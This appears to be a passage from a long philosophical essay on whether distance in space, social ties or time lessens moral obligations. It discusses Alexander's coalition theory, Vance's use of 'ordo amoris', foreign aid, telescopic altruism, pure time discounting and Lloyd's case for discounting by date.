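The theory also treats its two rules differently without fully explaining why. If a deal we would have made before birth binds us, we should have to pay into the fund as well as rescue people nearby. But if we are bound only by rules that others actually follow, a passer-by in a society where everyone ignored drowning children would betray nobody by ignoring them too. Whether the theory gives distant people equal standing also depends on who takes part in the deal. Rawls used the original position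 to choose principles of justice for a single society, and a defender of partiality could limit Alexander's coalition to fellow citizens. Alexander includes everyone on Earth, so his theory assumes that distant people have equal standing rather than proving it.

Limiting the duty helps with a common objection to Singer, that impartial concern demands too much. In the 2013 comments on Slate Star Codex, komponisto wrote that such arguments made him feel like a lion who had suddenly "realized" that he ought to be a vegetarian. Another commenter, orthonormal, admitted to being mostly selfish and to caring more about close friends than about strangers, but concluded from utilitarian reasoning that the money people do give away, perhaps 10% of their income, should do as much good as possible. Alexander now similarly thinks people should give between 1% and 10% of their income to effective charities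 and then not feel obliged to do more.

This limit is easy to follow, but it does not refute Singer. Someone who has given her 10% can still save another life at little cost, and Singer denied that other people's failure to give reduces what we owe. The objection also concerns how much we owe in total, not whom we owe it to, so a person can refuse to give more than a tenth of her income and still care as much about a villager in the Congo as about a stranger across the street.

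### The order of love

In January 2025, US Vice President JD Vance defended a different ranking. He told Fox News that people love their family first, then their neighbour, community and fellow citizens, and only then the rest of the world, according to Local 10's *What is 'ordo amoris?'* (2025), an Associated Press report. When critics objected, he told them to look up *ordo amoris*, a Catholic idea about the right order of love, and called it common sense that we owe more to our children than to "a stranger who lives thousands of miles away". A sympathetic article from Word on Fire (2025), a Catholic organisation, quotes him adding that this "doesn't mean you hate people" from other countries.

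This is partiality, though Vance's example mixes it with physical distance, since his stranger is both unrelated to us and far away. If our own child moved thousands of miles away and a stranger moved in next door, few people would put the stranger first. Vance was also defending the administration's immigration policy, and the migrants it wanted to deport were already in the United States. He ranks them below American citizens on the other side of the country, even for people who live next door to them.

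The theologians behind *ordo amoris* gave need and place a larger role than Vance did. Augustine wrote that we should love everyone equally, but because we cannot do good to everyone, we should give special regard to people whom "the accidents of time, or place, or circumstance" bring closer to us. This closely resembles Alexander's coalition, because in both, nearness determines whom we help but doesn't make anyone more worthy of help. Thomas Aquinas thought we should do most for those closest to us, but sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before our own father, if our father's need is less urgent. Alexander's starving villagers seem to be in that kind of extreme need.

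Pope Francis (2025), in *Letter of the Holy Father Francis to the Bishops*, wrote on 10 February that "Christian love is not a concentric expansion of interests" and that we discover the true *ordo amoris* by meditating on the parable of the Good Samaritan. The letter opposes mass deportations and does not name Vance, though Religion News Service's *Pope Francis takes aim at Vance's definition of 'ordo amoris'* (2025) described it as apparent criticism of him. In the parable, two travellers pass a wounded man on the other side of the road, but a Samaritan, a foreigner, stops to help. Social distance is no excuse for failing to help him, but he is physically close to the Samaritan, so the parable does not settle what we owe people we will never meet.

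In *The problem with JD Vance's theology of 'ordo amoris'* (2025), the theologian Stephen Pope connects Vance's ranking with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. In *Revisiting the Ordo Amoris* (2026), he argues that any Christian ordering of love today must give high priority to the world's poorest people, at home and abroad.

### A budget share instead of a ratio

Alexander entered this dispute to defend PEPFAR, an American programme that supplies AIDS drugs in Africa, which the administration had briefly paused. It costs about $6 billion a year, and Alexander estimates that it saves about 250,000 lives a year. In *Money Saved By Canceling Programs Does Not Immediately Flow To The Best Possible Alternative*, he agreed that people should save a brother before a stranger, but said that nobody's brother was in danger here. If the government cancelled PEPFAR, the money would return to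 general federal spending rather than go to the best programme for Americans. Alexander guesses it would do a hundredth as much good there, the equivalent of saving 2,500 American lives. Someone would have to value an American more than a hundred times as much as a foreigner to prefer that outcome.

The argument depends heavily on that factor of a hundred. Alexander first guessed a thousand, then adapted the lower figure from the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison of charities. If PEPFAR were only ten times as effective as the alternative, someone who valued an American twenty times as much as a foreigner could cancel it without contradicting themselves.

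Alexander does not think such ratios are the right approach. He warns that once a group has any fixed moral weight, the calculation soon overwhelms everything else we value. His 2013 essay relied on the same kind of multiplication. He would instead have the government spend about 1% of its budget on foreign aid, as effectively as possible, and consider its obligations to foreigners met. He puts the current share at 0.7%. PEPFAR takes less than 0.1% and is among the best aid programmes, so he thinks it should be one of the last to be cut.

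This is a compromise with partiality. Alexander admits that he has no principled way to arrive at 1%, and a fixed share doesn't grow with the number of people who need help, so if a famine doubled that number, each would get half as much. But the proposal lets people who disagree about the value of a foreigner's life agree on a policy, and it still requires the government to spend the money where it does the most good. Clarke (2026), in *Global Catholic charity head says they're doing 'less with less'*, reported in October that some foreign aid had resumed but that humanitarian groups were still struggling to recover from the cuts of 2025.

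### Telescopic altruism

Vance also claimed that the "far left" had inverted the order of love. Critics call this supposed habit of caring about distant people at the expense of those nearby "telescopic altruism". In *Against The Concept Of Telescopic Altruism*, published in early 2026, Alexander replies that hardly anyone has this habit. He argues that an American who is angry about 50,000 deaths in Gaza would surely be angrier if an army killed 50,000 of her neighbours. She may care less about the similar number of Americans killed by opioids each year, but people everywhere pay more attention to explosions than to health crises.

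The critics often share a heatmap from a psychology paper. Alexander explains that it shows the outer limit of people's concern, although it seems to show that liberals care more about amoebae and rocks than about their families. A liberal whose map is hottest at animals gives animals at least some weight, but may still care far more about her children. When the researchers asked directly about friends and family, liberals and conservatives barely differed.

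Another study in the same paper is better evidence for the critics. Participants had 100 "moral units" to share out, and conservatives gave more of theirs to people close to them. Alexander calls this an artefact of the design, because any unit given to a cousin has to be taken from someone else, whereas a decent person can be kind to both a cousin and a child. He is right about kindness, but money is limited in the same way as the units, so people who give to distant strangers have less left for those close to them, even if they love them no less.

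Other people may disapprove when effective altruists help distant strangers instead of people closer to them. Kyle Fiore Law, Dylan Campbell and Brendan Gaesser reported four studies of such judgments in *Biased Benevolence* (2022). Participants found helping distant strangers less morally acceptable than using the same resources to help someone closer, even when the strangers would benefit more. They also thought worse of the helper's relationships and cooperated less with the helper. Social distance still mattered when the researchers kept physical distance the same. The findings don't justify these attitudes, but they fit Alexander's suggestion that reputation enforces the duty to people close to us but not the rest of the coalition's deal.

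Alexander proposes that altruism is "correlated", meaning that people who are kind to distant groups tend to be kind to nearby ones too. He notes that most Democrats favour free school lunches at home as well as food aid abroad, and he offers maps on which liberal states do no worse on measures of family life. He concedes that support for school lunches may just reflect a general belief in government programmes.

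Ben Hoffman, in *Telescopes Need Good Lenses*, replies that the maps are misleading. Young couples in Oklahoma marry and then divorce, while similar couples in California break up without marrying, and recorded child abuse depends on how well each state detects it. These points undermine Alexander's statistics but don't show that telescopic altruism exists. Hoffman's evidence for it is largely anecdotal. For example, when he invited neighbours to make applesauce, they responded with a flyer for a political rally.

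### Knowing what helps

Hoffman has a better argument about knowledge. He says we can avoid harming people at any distance, but we can owe them help only if we understand their lives well enough to know what would help. He distrusts altruism towards people the altruist has no particular reason to understand, because the altruist won't learn of a mistake from anything in their own life. By contrast, two neighbours who help each other build barns soon find out whether the help was any good.

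This extends an exception that Singer allowed in 1972 and thought modern relief work had mostly removed. The philosopher Leif Wenar questioned that optimism in a 2024 *Wired* article, arguing that aid can do unintended harm. He also attacked the charity evaluator GiveWell for advertising estimates of lives saved while hedging them with doubts elsewhere. Defenders of effective altruism replied that donors can use such estimates to inform their judgement without trusting them completely, as people do with other uncertain evidence. This is reasonable as long as someone is looking for the harms, since an estimate that leaves them out will be wrong however cautiously donors use it.

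Not knowing how best to help is a reason to choose projects carefully, not to give distant people less moral weight. We also don't always know less about problems that are farther away. When readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed telescopic altruism, some argued that we know more about problems nearby and have more control over them. Another reader answered that the drunks in his neighbourhood already received plenty of social services, and he had no idea how to help them. But giving HIV drugs to pregnant women in Africa cheaply prevents them from passing the virus to their babies.

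## Does distance in time reduce what we owe?

Many of the people our choices affect are distant from us in time. If the villagers in the Congo matter no less for living ten thousand kilometres away, it seems that people born a thousand years from now should matter no less for being born later. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations*, disputes this reasoning but quotes a clear statement of it by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. Kavka wrote in 1978 that people's location in space does not determine whether they are worthy of aid, and asked, "Why should location in time be any different?" The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves made the same comparison in an interview, saying that if suffering on the other side of the world matters as much as suffering here, it is "hard to see why the case of temporal distance would be any different". She gave the example of a child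 who will suffer terribly in 300 years, supposing that we can predict the suffering and could do as much about it as about a child's suffering today.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared two accidents. Someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger cannot use the distance as an excuse. Someone who leaves broken glass in the undergrowth, where it wounds a child a hundred years later, cannot use the delay as an excuse either. But both cases involve causing harm rather than failing to help, so a person who thinks we may ignore a distant famine could agree with Parfit about both.

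The remark about discounting by the yard that Bostrom quotes comes from an appendix to the same book. Parfit observes there that we tend to live with our families and near our pupils, patients and fellow citizens, yet nobody treats this as a reason to discount for distance itself. In an earlier essay, *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit had already called a discount for time "as little justified" as one for distance. In his satire, Alexander proposes the discount for distance that Parfit thought nobody would propose.

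The analogy persuades only people who accept its premise about place, which Kamm does not. It also assumes that time resembles space in the relevant way. We can send help in any direction in space but only forwards in time, and some defenders of discounting argue from that difference.

### Discounting for time or for something else

Economists routinely give future benefits less weight, but usually not because they think later people matter less. Broome, in *Discounting the Future*, uses "pure discounting" for giving less weight to well-being itself because it comes later, and observes that few economists actually defend it. The standard formula, which comes from the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, keeps this apart from the effect of growing wealth:

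*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *r* is the yearly rate at which extra consumption loses value, δ is the rate of pure time discounting, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1.5, an extra pound loses 3% of its value each year even when δ is zero, because it will go to richer people.

Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, recount that Ramsey thought δ should ideally be zero and blamed pure discounting on "the weakness of the imagination". But they also quote a passage in which Ramsey describes his picture of the world, where people fill the foreground and the stars are as small as threepenny bits. "I apply my perspective not merely to space but also to time", he wrote. The passage describes an outlook, much as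 McGinn describes our attitudes, and does not settle what we owe.

Uncertainty is another reason to discount that has nothing to do with when people live. In a review of climate policy, the economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1% a year solely to allow for the chance that humanity dies out before the benefits arrive. At that rate humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century.

Parfit used the example of nuclear waste to show why we should keep these reasons separate. At a pure discount rate of 5%, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths about 425 years later (Parfit gives 500 years in one chapter and 400 in the appendix). If we expected a cure for radiation sickness by then, we might think the later deaths a billion times less likely. We could then worry less about them, but only because they probably won't happen. Any that did happen would each be as bad as a death next year.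 A fixed yearly rate is also a poor measure of such reasons, since some of our successors may be poorer than we are and some predictions become more reliable over longer periods.

Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, tests whether time itself matters by imagining that the whole universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years and then carry on, with nobody noticing. You would have no less reason today to buy your partner a present for their birthday tomorrow, even though the birthday would be a thousand years further away. This is a good argument against the idea that elapsed time matters in itself, but a weaker one against the idea that time matters because of what happens during it.

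### Relativity, in jest and in earnest

One later work extends Alexander's formula directly. Derik K's *Moral relativity* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 April 2024, and the forum lists it among its *April Fools' Day* posts. It cites "Alexander 2013" as earlier work in Newtonian physics and brings the theory up to date with Einstein. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about how much time separates two events, but they all agree on a quantity called proper time, τ:

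τ² = Δ*t*² − Δ*x*²/*c*²

Δ*t* is the time between the events, Δ*x* is the distance between them, and *c* is the speed of light. Because of the minus sign, distance in space offsets distance in time. Polaris is about 440 light years away, so for an event there in 2464, 440 years after the post, τ is zero and no discount applies. At a discount rate of 1% a year, someone on Earth in 2464 would count for about an eightieth of a person today, while an alien on Polaris in the same year would count fully. This reverses Alexander's law by making remote strangers matter more.

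Derik K offers readers three options. They can let morality depend on how fast they are moving, send starships at nearly the speed of light to rescue drowning aliens, or count everyone equally at every place and date and become longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Other options exist, such as measuring time by the decision-maker's clock. The formula also gives no answer for aliens living on Polaris today, because τ² is negative for them. If moral weight fell with the square of proper time, the aliens of 2464 would be infinitely important, like the self in the original essay.

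The economist Tyler Cowen had already used relativity in a serious argument about discounting the future. In Cowen (2007), *Caring about the distant future*, astronauts leave at almost the speed of light and return millions of years later, having hardly aged. Cowen asks whether discounting means we should not give them enough fuel to land safely. If we wouldn't let them die, he asks, how do they differ from anyone else alive at that date? An earlier version, *The economics of relativity* on Marginal Revolution, also asked what a currency should be worth in a very fast spaceship.

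Someone who discounted by proper time could give the astronauts their fuel, since little time passes on board. But the people waiting at the landing site would then count for almost nothing, while the astronauts stepping out to meet them would count almost fully. That is hard to accept, though Cowen's case involves more than time. We know these astronauts and sent them on the mission, so we may have a special duty to bring them home that we don't have to people not yet born.

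Nick Beckstead's Separated Worlds example, in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, removes such ties. Two planets full of good lives are too far apart to affect each other. By the planets' own clocks they exist at the same time, but to an observer on a fast comet, one planet is gone before the other appears. A theory that treats time differently from space may imply that the same history is better from one standpoint than from the other. Beckstead finds it very hard to believe that a world's value depends on an observer's speed.

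A thought experiment on the Effective Altruism Forum uses the same physics to argue against combining discounting with moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false for everyone. Anna and Christoph cross a square at right angles, each at half the speed of light, and meet in the middle, where there is one carrot. Anna could take it to Elsa, or Christoph could take it to Sven. Elsa and Sven would enjoy it equally, and according to clocks in the square, either delivery would arrive at the same time. But Anna and Christoph would each measure their own delivery as the earlier one. If earlier pleasures count for more, "Anna should take the carrot" is true for Anna and false for Christoph.

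The contradiction disappears if different people can have different duties. If Elsa were Anna's sister and Sven were Christoph's brother, each traveller might have a duty to take the carrot, and each could agree that the other had one too. Someone who discounts can treat nearness in time like kinship. This defends discounting as an account of what each of us owes, but not as a measure of how good an outcome is, which was Beckstead's concern.

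Relativity also raises problems for theories that don't discount. Alexander's joke began with the problem of comparing outcomes in an infinite universe, which some philosophers try to solve by adding up value over ever larger regions of space and time. Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, shows that the results can then depend on the observer's speed. Wilkinson considers this absurd but thinks such theories can avoid it with tools from physics, so a conflict with relativity doesn't necessarily refute a theory.

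### The bunker

Lloyd defends the view that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, and names it Robust Temporalism. On this view, we must sometimes save a smaller group of people who are nearer in time over a larger group who are further away, while a milder view would only allow it. The relevant distance is the time between the choice and when people would be harmed or benefit.

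In Lloyd's main case, someone trapped for life in a military bunker can disable one of two missiles. The first will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the second a town of 6,000 people in seventy years. Lloyd reports that many people he has asked would disable the first. If a duty to save grows in proportion to the number of people, the duty to disable the first missile is stronger only if each person's claim weakens by more than a sixth over seventy years. A discount of about 0.26% a year would be enough.

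Sceptics might blame a failure of imagination. The economist Arthur Pigou did this when he called people's "telescopic faculty" defective because they neglect their own future. Lloyd replies that we picture 5,000 strangers today hardly more vividly than 6,000 strangers in seventy years, especially if we suppose the towns will be much alike.

Survey evidence on what people think is less settled. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed 3,000 households and found that people care less about saving lives in the future than today. Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, asked 401 people different versions of the question and found that the answers depended heavily on the wording.

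| What Frederick asked | Result |
|---|---|
| Is a death from pollution next year worse than one in 100 years? | 64% called them equally bad |
| Save 300 lives in this generation, or 100 in each of three generations? | 80% preferred the even spread |
| How many lives saved in 100 years would match 100 saved this year? | The median answer was 324 |
| Save 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years, or 55 now and 105 in 25 years? | 54% preferred the first |

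The philosopher Simon Caney cites the first two results as evidence that people do not favour discounting. Lloyd replies that people can think two deaths equally bad but still feel a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. He adds that the even spread may have appealed because it was fair between generations. Lloyd thinks the last two results suggest that people do favour discounting. The median of 324 implies a rate of about 1.2% a year, and preferring the first programme in the last question makes sense on numbers alone only if the weight given to a life falls by at least 0.8% a year.

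But Frederick himself doubted how robust such answers are. Asking people to trade lives now against lives later may suggest to them that they should discount. They may also not believe that a programme will save the promised lives a century from now, in which case they are discounting for uncertainty. Lloyd thinks the survey supports him on balance, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from a single study. His warning deserves more emphasis than his conclusion, because most respondents seem to discount under one wording and not under another.

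### Shared regions of concern

Lloyd explains why time should matter using a person's "region of moral concern", the part of space and time that the person can physically affect from a given place and moment. Nothing can travel faster than light or into the past, so the region is a cone that widens into the future. The person in the bunker and the residents of the first town, five days later, can affect almost all the same events. The residents of the second town cannot affect anything that happens in the next seventy years. Lloyd suggests that sharing the burden of concern for the same events is a relationship, like friendship or common nationality, and that it strengthens the duty to help.

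The same reasoning does not make nearby people matter more. Suppose you could save one of two people who will otherwise die on the same day, one next door and the other in the Congo. Since you can save either, both deaths lie within your cone, and so does everything that either person could affect from that day on. Your cone therefore overlaps equally with each of theirs. This lets Lloyd discount the duty to save by date but not by place, and so answer Kavka without agreeing with Kamm.

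What Lloyd calls "spooky" duties are an exception. They concern effects on people that never physically reach them. Some philosophers think, for example, that destroying an artist's work after the artist's death makes the artist's life go worse. If such duties exist and weaken with time, they must also weaken slightly with distance in space. Light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so even for a man on the Moon, distance would weaken the duty less than a four-second delay would weaken a duty to your neighbour.

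This avoids the analogy with space, but the relationship seems too weak to justify owing each other more. Beard and Kaczmarek object that people alive today might have owned slaves, and would then have shared a duty of reparation that future people could not share. They find it absurd that people should owe each other more because they might have committed a wrong together. Lloyd also cannot appeal to the duties people actually share. On that view, a man might have to save his ex-wife from a fire before their daughter, because he and his ex-wife share duties to the same children.

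Lloyd also admits to having no definition of the degree of overlap, partly because space and time may be endless. Without one, we cannot tell whether seventy years reduces a person's claim by a sixth or by a millionth. If people go on affecting events for millions of years, seventy years is a tiny part of what the two towns could share with the person in the bunker. Another awkward result is that animals, which have no duties, have no region of moral concern, so being near us in time gives them no extra claim.

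Beard and Kaczmarek prefer to start from the fact that people can help later generations but not earlier ones. They imagine a mining accident in which a narrow tunnel lets rescuers pass from shaft A to shaft B but not back. Miners in B can receive help from both shafts, while those in A depend on rescuers already there. If everyone is to receive equal care, the rescuers in A should favour their own shaft, and people alive now should likewise favour one another. This is a good reason to leave some problems to later generations, but it doesn't apply to harms that only we can prevent. Lloyd's bunker is such a case, because only the person trapped inside can save either town.

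### How low the weight can fall

Lloyd doesn't think the discount can continue indefinitely. At a constant yearly rate, moral weight falls towards zero, so at some date one life now outweighs a billion lives then. At 1% a year, this takes ln(10⁹)/ln(1.01), or about 2,080 years. Under an inverse-square law in which a person one year away has full weight, it takes √10⁹, or about 31,600 years. The inverse-square figure depends on the unit, as Alexander's estimate of overseas giving does. If full weight is set at one day instead of one year, it takes less than 87 years.

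Lloyd finds such results extremely implausible at any distance, and argues that moral weight must level off above zero. On this view, nearness in time, like friendship, adds to a general duty we have to everyone, and the general duty remains after the added duty has faded. The table shows how many lives at each date would matter as much as one life now. In the last column, four fifths of a person's weight shrinks by 1% a year and the remaining fifth, a share chosen only for illustration, is permanent.

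| Years from now | 1% a year | Inverse-square, one-year unit | 1% a year, levelling off at one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 10,000 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 1 million | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁴³ | 100 million | 5.0 |

What we owe keeps shrinking indefinitely under both the inverse-square law and the 1% annual rate. The inverse-square law reduces it much more at first, but after about 1,465 years the 1% rate reduces it more.

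The drawback of a discount that levels off is that priorities can reverse merely because time passes. Only a constant yearly rate guarantees that they won't. Suppose a long line of caretakers tends the bunker, and the missiles will fire seventy years apart, the one aimed at the smaller town first. Under the discount in the last column, a caretaker more than about 210 years before the first launch ought to save the 6,000, but later caretakers ought to save the 5,000. An inverse-square law produces the same reversal about 730 years before the first launch. The early caretakers would have a moral reason to jam the controls to stop their successors from changing the decision, even if they knew every successor would act perfectly.

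Lloyd accepts this and compares it to the case of a morally perfect man setting up a charitable foundation. His wife is an archaeologist, so he wants it to support a museum of ancient Mesopotamia. He knows that she will die and that he will later marry a cancer researcher, whose work he will then have a stronger duty to support. So he has some reason now to write a charter he can't change later. The example shows that duties can shift in this way, but a second marriage is a new commitment, whereas only the date changes between the caretakers and the two towns.

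### Children and grandchildren

Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, explores a defence of giving less weight to later generations that rests on kinship instead of time. Each of us may care more about our own children than about strangers, but that doesn't settle how an individual should weigh other people's descendants. Mogensen therefore treats everyone now alive as a single community, with the next generation as its children and the one after as its grandchildren. The community's special concern may weaken with each generation. The title comes from Stern, whom Mogensen quotes as calling this the "only ethical argument for positive δ that has some traction".

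Parfit had raised two objections to discounting for kinship. He argued that the discount should level off, because we ought not to give our remote descendants less weight than we give strangers, and that it should not apply to grave harms. He thought it would be no more acceptable for an American nuclear test to kill several people if it were moved to the Indian Ocean so that the victims were foreigners, and he thought the same about victims in the far future.

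Riedener adds that kinship cannot justify a discount steep enough to answer longtermists, who point to the enormous number of people who may live in the future. A pure discount of only 0.01% a year would make our interests more than 10⁴³ times as important as those of people living in a million years. Discounting for kinship, by contrast, never makes a descendant matter less than an unrelated person alive today, and we ought to care considerably about such people. If we could affect a quadrillion people who matter at least that much, that would outweigh almost anything else. The same is true of any discount that levels off at a fraction like one fifth, since a quadrillion people would still count as much as 200 trillion people do without a discount.

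Riedener looks for reasons that don't depend on the date. We have little idea how people will live in a million years, so we can't genuinely appreciate what will make their lives good. Riedener thinks that living mainly for their sake would therefore make our own lives less authentic. This might weaken our reason to promote their art or friendships, but it is a weaker reason to ignore their pain, which we could recognise without knowing anything else about how they live.
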